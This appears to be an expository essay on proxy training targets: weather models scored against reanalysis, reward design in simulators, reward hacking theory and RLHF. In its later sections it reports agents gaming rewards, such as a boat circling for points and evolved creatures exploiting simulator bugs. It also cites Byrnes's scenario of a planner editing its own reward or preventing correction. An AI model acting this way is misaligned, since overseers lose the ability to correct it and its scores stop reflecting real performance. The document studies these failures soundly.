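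A reading also changes the estimates for nearby places. Suppose the forecast for a second place, which has no thermometer, is 12 degrees. If the model's errors at the two places have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate for the second place rises by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 degrees, to 12.4. In the finished dataset, this number looks just like the 14.5 for the place with a thermometer.

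ECMWF applies the same principle to the whole atmosphere at once. For each 12-hour window, its software searches for a starting state that keeps the physical model's run close to both the previous forecast and the observations.

### Where the physical model fills the gaps

Surface stations are concentrated in rich countries. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 airport stations and about 15,000 others, the latter mostly in Europe and North America, and found large gaps in the Andes, the Himalayas and the high-latitude oceans. Satellites pass over these regions, but they measure radiation, so temperature has to be inferred. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physical model fills the gaps using known relationships between variables, and that forecasting models trained on its output learn those relationships implicitly.

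Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. ERA5 loses less information than this figure suggests, because neighbouring satellite readings largely repeat one another. Gaps in the observations are more serious in earlier decades, in the stratosphere and in the southern hemisphere. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that the extra observations in ERA6, ERA5's successor, improve the analysis most in the stratosphere and the southern hemisphere.

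ERA5 can also be wrong where observations are plentiful. When Storm Egon reached the French coast in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second. The maximum was 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in an early run of ERA6. A forecast of the observed gust would have counted as nearly 8 metres per second too high if scored against ERA5.

### Blurred forecasts and probabilistic training

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes. That mean can be a weather map that never happens. Suppose a narrow storm will hit one of three neighbouring towns, each equally likely, with wind of 20 metres per second in that town and 5 in the others. The best prediction is then 10 metres per second in all three towns, which matches none of the possible outcomes.

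| Forecast | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in one town, picked at random | 100 | 6.7 |
| No storm anywhere | 75 | 5.0 |
| Wind of 10 in every town | 50 | 6.7 |
| Three forecasts, each with the storm in a different town | 50 (for their average) | 3.3 |

Under squared error, forecasting a wind of 10 everywhere scores best, although no town will have that wind. Forecasting a realistic storm scores worst, even worse than forecasting none, because a storm forecast for the wrong town counts as a false alarm there and a miss where the storm hits. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It grows for forecasts further ahead, as the storm's position becomes less certain. When Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on longer sequences, its longer-range scores improved and its maps became blurrier.

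A single run of a physical model doesn't blur in this way, so squared error puts it at a disadvantage. To measure this effect, Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to GraphCast and to HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physical forecast. GraphCast beat HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time before blurring and on 88.0% after, so blurring explains little of its lead.

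For extremes, machine-learned forecasts are the ones at a disadvantage. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute a global study which found that machine-learned forecasters underestimate record temperatures. They point out that the study compared estimates of the mean with single physical runs. When a record was broken, HRES, one such run, was hotter than the average of ECMWF's physical forecasts more than 80% of the time. Scoring only record-breaking occasions favours forecasts that tend to predict higher temperatures.

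Lang and colleagues avoided blurring by training the AIFS to produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same moment. Their loss is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, this is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so three copies of the same cautious forecast score worse than three different forecasts that cover the possible outcomes. In the storm example, the varied ensemble has half the CRPS of the blurred forecast.

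The formula is slightly inaccurate for small ensembles, and the AIFS trained with only two or four members. The usual correction replaces $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, but then if every member except one matches the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues prevented this by using a weighted mix of the two formulas, 95% corrected and 5% original. The resulting forecasts kept their fine detail for ten days, while those of the AIFS trained on squared error lost it. The ensemble also beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on most variables and lead times.

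CRPS still scores each place separately. If one forecast in an ensemble had storms in all three towns and the other two forecasts had none, the ensemble would also score 3.3. A low CRPS therefore does not guarantee that any single map is plausible.

### The particle-jet detector and Boge's two kinds of misalignment

Squared error caused a different problem in particle physics. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* recounts how physicists used a network to look for signs of unknown physics in jets, the sprays of particles produced when other particles decay. The network was an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The physicists trained it on images of ordinary simulated jets, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly and so reveal them as anomalies.

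Early results were promising. In 2021, Finke and colleagues swapped the two kinds of jet, training the detector on those that had served as anomalies and testing it on the ordinary ones, and it stopped working. The former anomalies had more bright pixels and more structure, and a network that had learned to rebuild them could rebuild the simpler jets too. The earlier success had depended on the anomalies being more complex than the training images.

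Finke and colleagues traced the fault to squared error, which falls fastest when the network gets bright pixels right. A pixel of brightness 1 that is 10% off adds 0.01 to the total, while a pixel of brightness 0.05 adds only 0.0025 even if the network misses it completely. Learning faint features therefore reduced the error very little, even though a new particle might show up in them.

Boge, a philosopher of science, calls this inadvertent misalignment because the physicists wanted to discover new phenomena but had unknowingly set the network a different task. Such a mistake can look like success for a long time. He contrasts it with conscious misalignment, in which researchers knowingly train for something other than their scientific aim. His example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its loss mainly measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions,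 and includes nothing about how a protein folds. Biologists who want to understand folding know that they are getting predictions instead. Boge considers this much less worrying, since the predictions are valuable in themselves and the network may have learned some of the underlying physics.

Weather forecasting has both known and undiscovered faults. Lam and colleagues knew that ERA5's rainfall was biased and left rainfall out of their evaluation, but any bias that nobody has found is still in the training data. Even a known fault can mislead people who haven't been told about it, such as someone who takes a blurred ten-day map for a likely state of the weather.

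### Scoring against ERA5, other analyses and stations

Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 but HRES against its own analyses, because HRES starts from those analyses and would otherwise have had an error before forecasting anything. They also avoided starting GraphCast from ERA5's values for midnight and noon, which draw on observations from up to nine hours later and would have given it information about the weather it had to predict. These precautions make the comparison fairer, but a forecast that is a degree too cold over a mountain still isn't penalized if its reference is also a degree too cold there.

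The choice of reference matters most for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted how often in 2022 the temperature at a grid point on land broke the record for that place, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 records and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational analysis uses a newer model, more observations and a finer grid, so it shows detail in mountains that ERA5 smooths away.

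They then compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two of Google DeepMind's machine-learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, both trained partly on the operational analysis. Scored against that analysis, both predicted records better than the physical ensemble. Three days ahead, their Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecast probability) were 21% and 24% better. Scored against ERA5, their lead mostly disappeared, and at midnight Greenwich time the physical ensemble was better. In 2020, an older version of WeatherGen trained only on ERA5 was the worst forecaster when scored against the operational analysis, but it clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5.

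Readings from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the newer machine-learned ensembles, by 7% to 19%. This is the best evidence of the three, but the readings are not fully independent, because ERA5 and the operational analysis had both already used them. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) also tests against station readings and describes the test as independent of reanalysis, but the researchers first screened out readings that differed too much from ERA5. This removes errors from broken thermometers, but it may also remove the days when ERA5 was most wrong.

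The learned forecaster does not always do better when forecasts are checked against station readings. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's two ensembles on wind speed at 9,246 stations in late 2025. The learned ensemble, the AIFS, had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physical ensemble at every lead time. ECMWF's own comparison, which used other stations and an earlier period, had found the AIFS better everywhere except in the south. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the physical model may have done better partly because its grid is finer, at 9 kilometres rather than 30. Both ensembles did worse than a simple forecast made from each station's 50 latest readings. A statistical correction fitted to recent local readings greatly improved both ensembles and left only a small difference between them.

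*AICON* (2026) reports that the German weather service's learned model improved on its physical model against both references, but by much more against analyses than against observations. It attributes some of the difference to the interpolation needed to compare a grid with a station. In a Danish case in *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025), a learned forecaster did worse than the physical one against a reanalysis but made similar errors at stations, probably because the physical forecaster shared some of the reanalysis's biases.

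### Forecasters trained on observations

One way to avoid the problems with reanalysis is to train without it. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced an ECMWF system that learns to predict future satellite and station observations directly from earlier raw ones. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compared a newer version with ECMWF's physical model, run at the same resolution, over the northern hemisphere in June 2022. At the shortest range, GraphDOP's typical error for surface temperature was 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the physical model. GraphDOP remained more accurate for about four days for surface temperature and for all ten days for surface wind. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were equally accurate for the first day or so, after which the physical model was better.

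The surface result probably overstates GraphDOP's skill. ECMWF trained it to minimise squared error against observations and then scored it on the square root of the same measure, so it could improve its score by blurring its forecasts and by learning the quirks of individual stations. The physical model had neither advantage. The upper-air result is harder to dismiss, since GraphDOP did worse than the physical model there despite its advantages. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), which presents a regional Microsoft system that learns from local observations, also finds that models of this type still perform significantly worse than operational physical models.

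Other groups train on both reanalysis and raw observations. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), which calls earlier systems "reanalysis emulators", does this so that the reanalysis keeps the forecasts physically consistent while the observations correct the reanalysis's errors. In WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues combined analyses with station readings, satellite images and rainfall estimates, and kept 5% of the land stations out of training. At the held-out airport stations, its short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the physical ensemble's. Scores at stations used in training were only a few per cent better, so the system had learned something that also applied elsewhere, which is stronger evidence than GraphDOP's.

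Even observations of rainfall differ from one another. WeatherNext 3 has two rainfall outputs, each trained on a different satellite-based estimate. The output trained on IMERG, a NASA product, is more accurate than the other when scored against IMERG, but less accurate when scored against American ground radar. The other output's error, measured by CRPS, is lower than that of earlier forecasters by up to 60% against IMERG, 30% against radar and 10% against rain gauges, although the gauge comparison used daily totals and the others used six-hour totals.

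Learning from observations could also improve the starting point of a forecast. *HealDA* (2026) notes that forecasting models trained on reanalysis still need a high-quality analysis to start from. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate that better starting points could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, while better forecasting models could extend them by one to two.

### Testing a thermometer without a better thermometer

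Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes a similar problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early physicists wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms. To find out, they had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer. An alcohol thermometer couldn't settle the question, because nobody knew whether alcohol expanded evenly either.

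In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether those of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, though this did not prove that they were right.

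Chang argues more broadly that people can improve a standard without starting from a perfect one. They first judged heat by touch, and trusted early instruments because these mostly agreed with touch. The instruments were more consistent, so people began using them to correct touch, for instance when the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Later, people used better instruments and theories to correct the early ones. He calls this *epistemic iteration*.

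The work on ERA6 looks much like this. Researchers use observations to correct the physical model's forecasts, and they also correct the observations, for example by reconstructing the paths of weather balloons and adjusting their temperature records. Hersbach and colleagues list repairs to known faults in ERA5, including jumps in its soil data. Storm Egon's gusts are closer to the observed maximum in ERA6 than in ERA5. But ERA5 and the operational analysis would fail Regnault's test on record temperatures, even though they come from versions of the same model and share many observations.

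A forecasting model trained on ERA5 adds little to this process, because its agreement with ERA5 comes from its training. In one experiment in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025), researchers train a part-physical, part-learned model on analyses, use it to make new analyses, and retrain it on those. Only the observations blended in on each round can correct the model, so where there are none, it may repeat its mistakes.

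Weather researchers have good thermometers, which Chang's physicists did not. Their main problem is a shortage of readings. A new station in a Himalayan valley, for example, would show whether ERA5 is right about the temperature there. It is harder to check the average over a grid square 31 kilometres wide, which ERA5 estimates and no instrument measures. A station's reading can differ from that average without either being wrong.

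Until there are more stations, even systems trained on observations rely partly on analyses. When Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on station readings, its forecasts developed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some remote seas. They corrected this by adding values from ERA5 or the operational analysis at 2,000 random locations for each hour, as if there were stations there. The biases shrank greatly, and the scores at the held-out stations did not get worse. But few of those stations are in the regions that needed the correction, so the evidence that the correction worked there probably comes largely from the same analyses.

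## Simulators with exact rules and simulators with approximate physics

A program that applies the rules of chess correctly is always right about who has won. A robot's simulator only approximates real physics, so it can be wrong about the world, just as ERA5 can be wrong about the temperature in a valley. Either kind of simulator can also reward the wrong thing. People describing programs that cheat often confuse a bad reward with bad physics, though the two need different fixes.

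### How AlphaZero learns from the results of games

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. It starts with random moves and plays both sides. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Training repeats four steps:

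1. In each position, the program explores 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has tried less often. It works out each new position from the rules.
2. It chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. These proportions are written $\pi$.
3. When the game ends, the rules give a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
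4. The computer adjusts the network's numbers, $\theta$, to reduce the loss

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is squared error, so the best $v$ is the average result from that position. If the program wins 50% of its games from there, draws 30% and loses 20%, that average is 0.3. The second term is log loss, which trains the network to predict the moves the search favored. The last term penalizes large weights in the network.

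Although the proportions $\pi$ come from the program's own search, every finished game adds a result determined by the rules, independently of the network's estimates. This avoids the problem of training a forecaster on another model's output. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program will keep steering into it and losing, and those losses will lower the estimate.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to be both general and strong, because one design worked for chess, shogi and Go.

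For a designer who wants a program that wins, the intended target and the training target are the same, so there is no proxy to exploit. The two would differ if the designer wanted something else, such as games from which a beginner could learn. Even the training rules differed slightly from those of chess, because Silver and colleagues stopped very long games and scored them as draws. A player in a lost position could therefore gain by dragging the game out, and the network's inputs include the number of moves played. This probably had little effect on AlphaZero, but the same shortcut could matter in a game where stalling is easy.

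### Domain randomisation and the transfer gap

Engineers train robots in simulation because it is often much faster than real time and falls don't damage the robot. A policy that works well in simulation may do much worse on the real robot, which roboticists call the sim-to-real problem, or the transfer gap. According to *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024), the most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy in many versions of the simulator in the hope that it will also work on the real robot.

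The engineer first lists the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, the weight of an object or the position of a camera, and chooses a range for each. At the start of every attempt, the computer draws a set of values $\xi$ from these ranges. The policy acts in that version of the world and collects its reward. Training then searches for the policy with the best average over all the versions:

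$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is again a policy, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is its expected reward in the world with values $\xi$.

The ranges are part of the training target. Suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait, which earns 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, or a careful gait, which earns 7 on the floor with good grip and 6 on the slippery one.

| Share of simulated floors that are slippery | Average reward, fast gait | Average reward, careful gait |
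|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
| One in ten | 9 | 6.9 |
| Half | 5 | 6.5 |

If one simulated floor in ten is slippery, training still favours the fast gait, and the robot will fall whenever the floor is slippery. If half the floors are slippery, training favours the careful gait, which scores three points less than the fast one on every good floor. A policy that records its last few steps can do better than either by starting carefully and speeding up if its feet don't slip.

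OpenAI's work on a robot hand made the method well known. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) points out that domain randomisation, unlike several other ways of closing the gap, needs no data from the real world. Researchers had already used the method to train vision systems and then extended it to the physics. OpenAI's later version, automatic domain randomisation, widens the ranges as the policy improves, so engineers don't have to guess them all beforehand. The 2024 survey reports that this greatly improved transfer to the real hand for both the policies and the vision systems that tracked the object.

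*DexMani* (2026), which trains a robot hand to rotate objects, is a detailed example of current practice. At every step, the simulator adds random noise to the hand's joint angles and velocities. It changes the brightness, contrast and pixel values of every camera frame. At the start of each attempt, it changes the object's colour, the direction of the light, and the camera's position and aim. It adds noise to the touch sensors' force readings, then reduces each reading to contact or no contact. The real hand runs the resulting policy without further training.

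Some of these changes last much longer than others. Noise that the simulator redraws at every step tends to average out over an attempt, like random error in labels. A shifted camera stays shifted until the attempt ends, so the policy has to work despite a consistent error. Practice with noise that averages to zero is poor preparation for a real joint sensor that always reads two degrees too high. Recording touch only as contact or no contact helps in another way, because a simulator can miscalculate how hard a finger presses and still detect the contact correctly.

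Randomisation covers only errors in the properties that someone thought to vary. If the simulator treats a robot hand's soft rubber fingertips as rigid, the real hand may behave unlike any of the simulated ones, however widely the engineer varies the friction.

### Creatures that evolved to use errors in the physics

Training tends to find the simulator errors that make a task easier than it is in reality. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in digital evolution. In this method, a program copies designs with random changes and keeps the copies that score highest on a fitness function, which serves as the reward.

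In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator calculated motion using Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats velocities and forces as constant within each one. The error is small for slow movements but grows quickly for fast ones.

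A weight on a spring shows why. If it oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $h$, each step of the basic Euler method multiplies its energy by $1+\omega^2h^2$, although a real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant. When $\omega h$ is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% in 100 steps. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast has 2.7 times its original energy after the same 100 steps. Sims's swimmers gained energy from this kind of error by twitching.

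His jumping creatures benefited from a different bug. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those parts back out, and the robots vibrated along the surface.

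In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. He wanted smooth braking with little force on the plane and pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the program scored this as the gentlest possible landing.

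An engineer who tries a few sensible designs might never run into errors like these, but an evolutionary algorithm tests thousands of designs, few of them sensible, and keeps any that score well. Feldt found the overflow because he distrusted results that came so easily. Varying the friction or the weight of the aircraft would not have exposed it, since every version of the simulator would have contained the same error. The usual remedy is to repair the simulator and run the evolution again, as Sims did until his creatures moved in physically possible ways.

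### Separating wrong physics from a wrong reward

Sims's first attempts to produce walking creatures failed because of how he scored them. He measured each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. The simulator was correct, since a real tower would also move quickly for a moment as it toppled. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to measure its speed.

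Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, had to correct his scoring formula more than once. He first measured the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold because creatures grew into long, top-heavy poles that fell forwards and swung their feet into the air.

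An engineer can tell the two faults apart by repeating the behaviour in a more accurate simulator or in the real world. If the score drops sharply, the physics was wrong, as with the twitching swimmer, which would go nowhere in real water. If the score stays high but the behaviour still isn't what the engineer wanted, the reward was wrong, as it was for the falling towers.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, and the winning design put every atom in the same place. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a case of a badly chosen fitness function. It seems closer to an error in the physics, because the physicists did want low energy, but their energy model was wrong about atoms at the same point. The case is hard to classify because the model also supplied the fitness score, so the same error made the score wrong.

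OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. The game was the whole environment, so there was no physics to get wrong. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

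The trained agent stopped racing and instead circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The agent was superhuman by the measure it was trained on, and a larger network or more accurate water physics would probably only have made it better at circling.

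DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, a small reward for progress towards a goal. Such rewards make learning easier, but they can change which policy is best. One form is safe. The designer gives each state a potential, $\Phi$, such as the fraction of the course completed, and rewards a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma=1$, the rewards on any route that returns to its starting point add up to zero, because every gain in potential is lost on the way back. A boat rewarded this way would get no net reward from circling, whereas in CoastRunners the targets reappeared and gave points on every lap.

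### When a proxy reward is hackable

Mistakes like these raise the question of whether any proxy is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

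$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, a switch that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for missing the kitchen.

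That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the bedroom nine days in ten, and never cleans the attic. It earns a proxy reward of 0.9 a day and a true reward of 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The reason is that a policy's total is a weighted sum,

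$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. A designer who can adjust these numbers slightly in every direction can nearly always find an adjustment that raises one sum and lowers the other. The exceptions are a sum that never changes and two sums that always rise and fall together.

Skalse and colleagues show that ignoring policies no good learner would end up with does not help if the designer keeps every policy within some margin of the best proxy score, or every policy that is nearly free of randomness. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. But if the designer keeps only a finite set of policies, and they don't all behave alike, there is always some useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. The set of all policies without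 randomness is finite here, which is why the robot could safely ignore the kitchen. The theorem only guarantees that a safe proxy exists, though, and the proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even among those policies.

The definition is deliberately strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would never reach. They cite experiments in which other researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and maximising them led to reward hacking in five. So a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice, though the theorem gives no way to tell beforehand whether it will. They recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking any policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

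Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the robot's base policy is to clean each room at random on half of all days, it earns a true reward of 1.5 a day, and maximising the proxy for the attic and bedroom raises this to at least 2. If the base policy is to clean each room nine days in ten, it earns 2.7, and the same proxy could reduce that to 2. This definition is closer to what a designer worries about, but it requires a base policy worth comparing with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that, under its assumptions, a reward repaired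 with feedback cannot make the learner do worse than the base policy.

### Planning inside a learned simulator

Engineers can train a simulator instead of writing it by hand. GraphCast is a learned simulator of the atmosphere, though nobody uses it to choose actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a *world model* as one that predicts how an agent's actions will change the world and what reward will follow. A health assistant might use one to predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep, then suggest whichever looked better. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plans with a learned model of this sort instead of the written rules.

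A model's errors do more harm when a planner uses it to choose actions, because the planner searches for the highest predicted reward and so tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose every available plan is really worth 10, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predicted value of the best-looking plan will be about 11.5 if there are 10 plans, about 12.5 if there are 100, and nearly 14 if there are 10,000. Searching more plans makes the prediction worse without improving the result, which still averages 10. If some plans are dangerous and the model has little data on them, the planner may choose one of those.

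Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search averages over many of its network's estimates of positions, so the errors in those estimates tend to cancel. The usual method in chess programs takes the best move for each side at every level, which can carry the largest error up to the final decision. AlphaZero worked out the positions themselves from exact rules, whereas a learned world model can get those wrong too.

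Silver and Sutton propose to keep updating the model as the agent acts, so that experience corrects its mistakes. This should work well for plans that the model overrates, because the agent will try them and get worse results than the model predicted. But the agent may never try plans that the model underrates, so those errors can last. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises a more serious problem with learned estimates of value, which a planner relies on in the same way. Experience corrects them only after the agent has acted, which he argues is too late for some plans, such as one to edit its own reward function.

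### Rewards from the consequences of actions

Silver and Sutton want the consequences of actions to supply the reward as well as correct the model. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, because the expert will mark it down. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton hope that other systems could do the same with *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of actions. Exam results might supply the reward for an assistant that helps people learn a language, and carbon dioxide measurements might supply it for a scientific agent with the goal of limiting global warming.

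People can still report consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty is doing this, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is making a prediction. The eater's report is better evidence about the cake, however qualified the expert is.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can surpass its teachers when its reward comes from results, but the rules of chess had already settled which result mattered. Outside games, someone has to decide which result matters, and an exam result may reflect practice at exams more than the ability to hold a conversation. One of Silver and Sutton's examples of a grounded reward is the strength of a new material as measured in a simulator, which is the kind of measurement that Sims's swimmers made worthless.

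Byrnes gives an example of a real-world signal that is still a poor proxy. If a fitness assistant's reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the assistant could raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The tracker would correctly record movement, but the user would be no fitter. Measuring heart rate and sleep as well would block this trick but leave others. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any reward for a narrow task. If people judge the outcome by everything they value, the narrow reward is a proxy for those values and will be hackable.

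Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. They suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal, then adjusts the combination based on the user's satisfaction. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a perfect match, but expect people to notice a bad reward and correct it, much as managers do when their staff start gaming a target. Sims and Krcah worked the same way. Byrnes agrees that the method works today, but predicts that it will fail once a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, which Sims's block creatures could not do.

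The proposal also makes human judgement the final standard again, because user satisfaction decides which consequences count. Users would at least be judging what had happened to them rather than a forecast of it. They could still be mistaken about effects that they cannot see or that take years to appear. For example, a person who enjoyed the cake may not know how it affected their cholesterol.

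## Human approval as the reward for language models

A company that trains a chatbot to write apologies has to ask people which ones they prefer, because no rule or instrument can determine which of two apologies is better written. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these preferences into a reward. But chatbots also answer questions about medicine and history, where RLHF can reward wrong answers because people sometimes prefer them to right ones.

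### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that already writes fluently and that its developers have fitted to examples of good responses. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, so it is a policy in the same sense as a robot's rule for choosing movements. Training then has four steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person, the rater, picks the better one.
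2. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such comparisons. It is usually another language model, altered to output a single number for each response.
3. The language model answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
4. The computer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating training on human approval as supervised learning with a different loss. As the language model changes, the reward model has to score responses that look less and less like the ones raters compared.

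The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. In its simplest form, it gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ as

$$\Pr(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by 1, it is 73%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising log loss on the raters' choices. If 70 raters in 100 prefer one response, the loss is lowest when its reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. As with the 70 As and 30 Bs, the fitted number is the same whether the other 30 made mistakes or have different tastes.

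The last two steps search for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\ln(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over the responses the trained model writes. If the starting model gave a response 1% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

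The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of the two responses that split the raters 70 to 30. If $\lambda$ is 1, the trained model gives the one most raters preferred 70% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the odds in favour of that response are nearly 4,800 to 1, so the model gives it almost every time even though 30% of raters preferred the other.

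### From a good answer to a reward score

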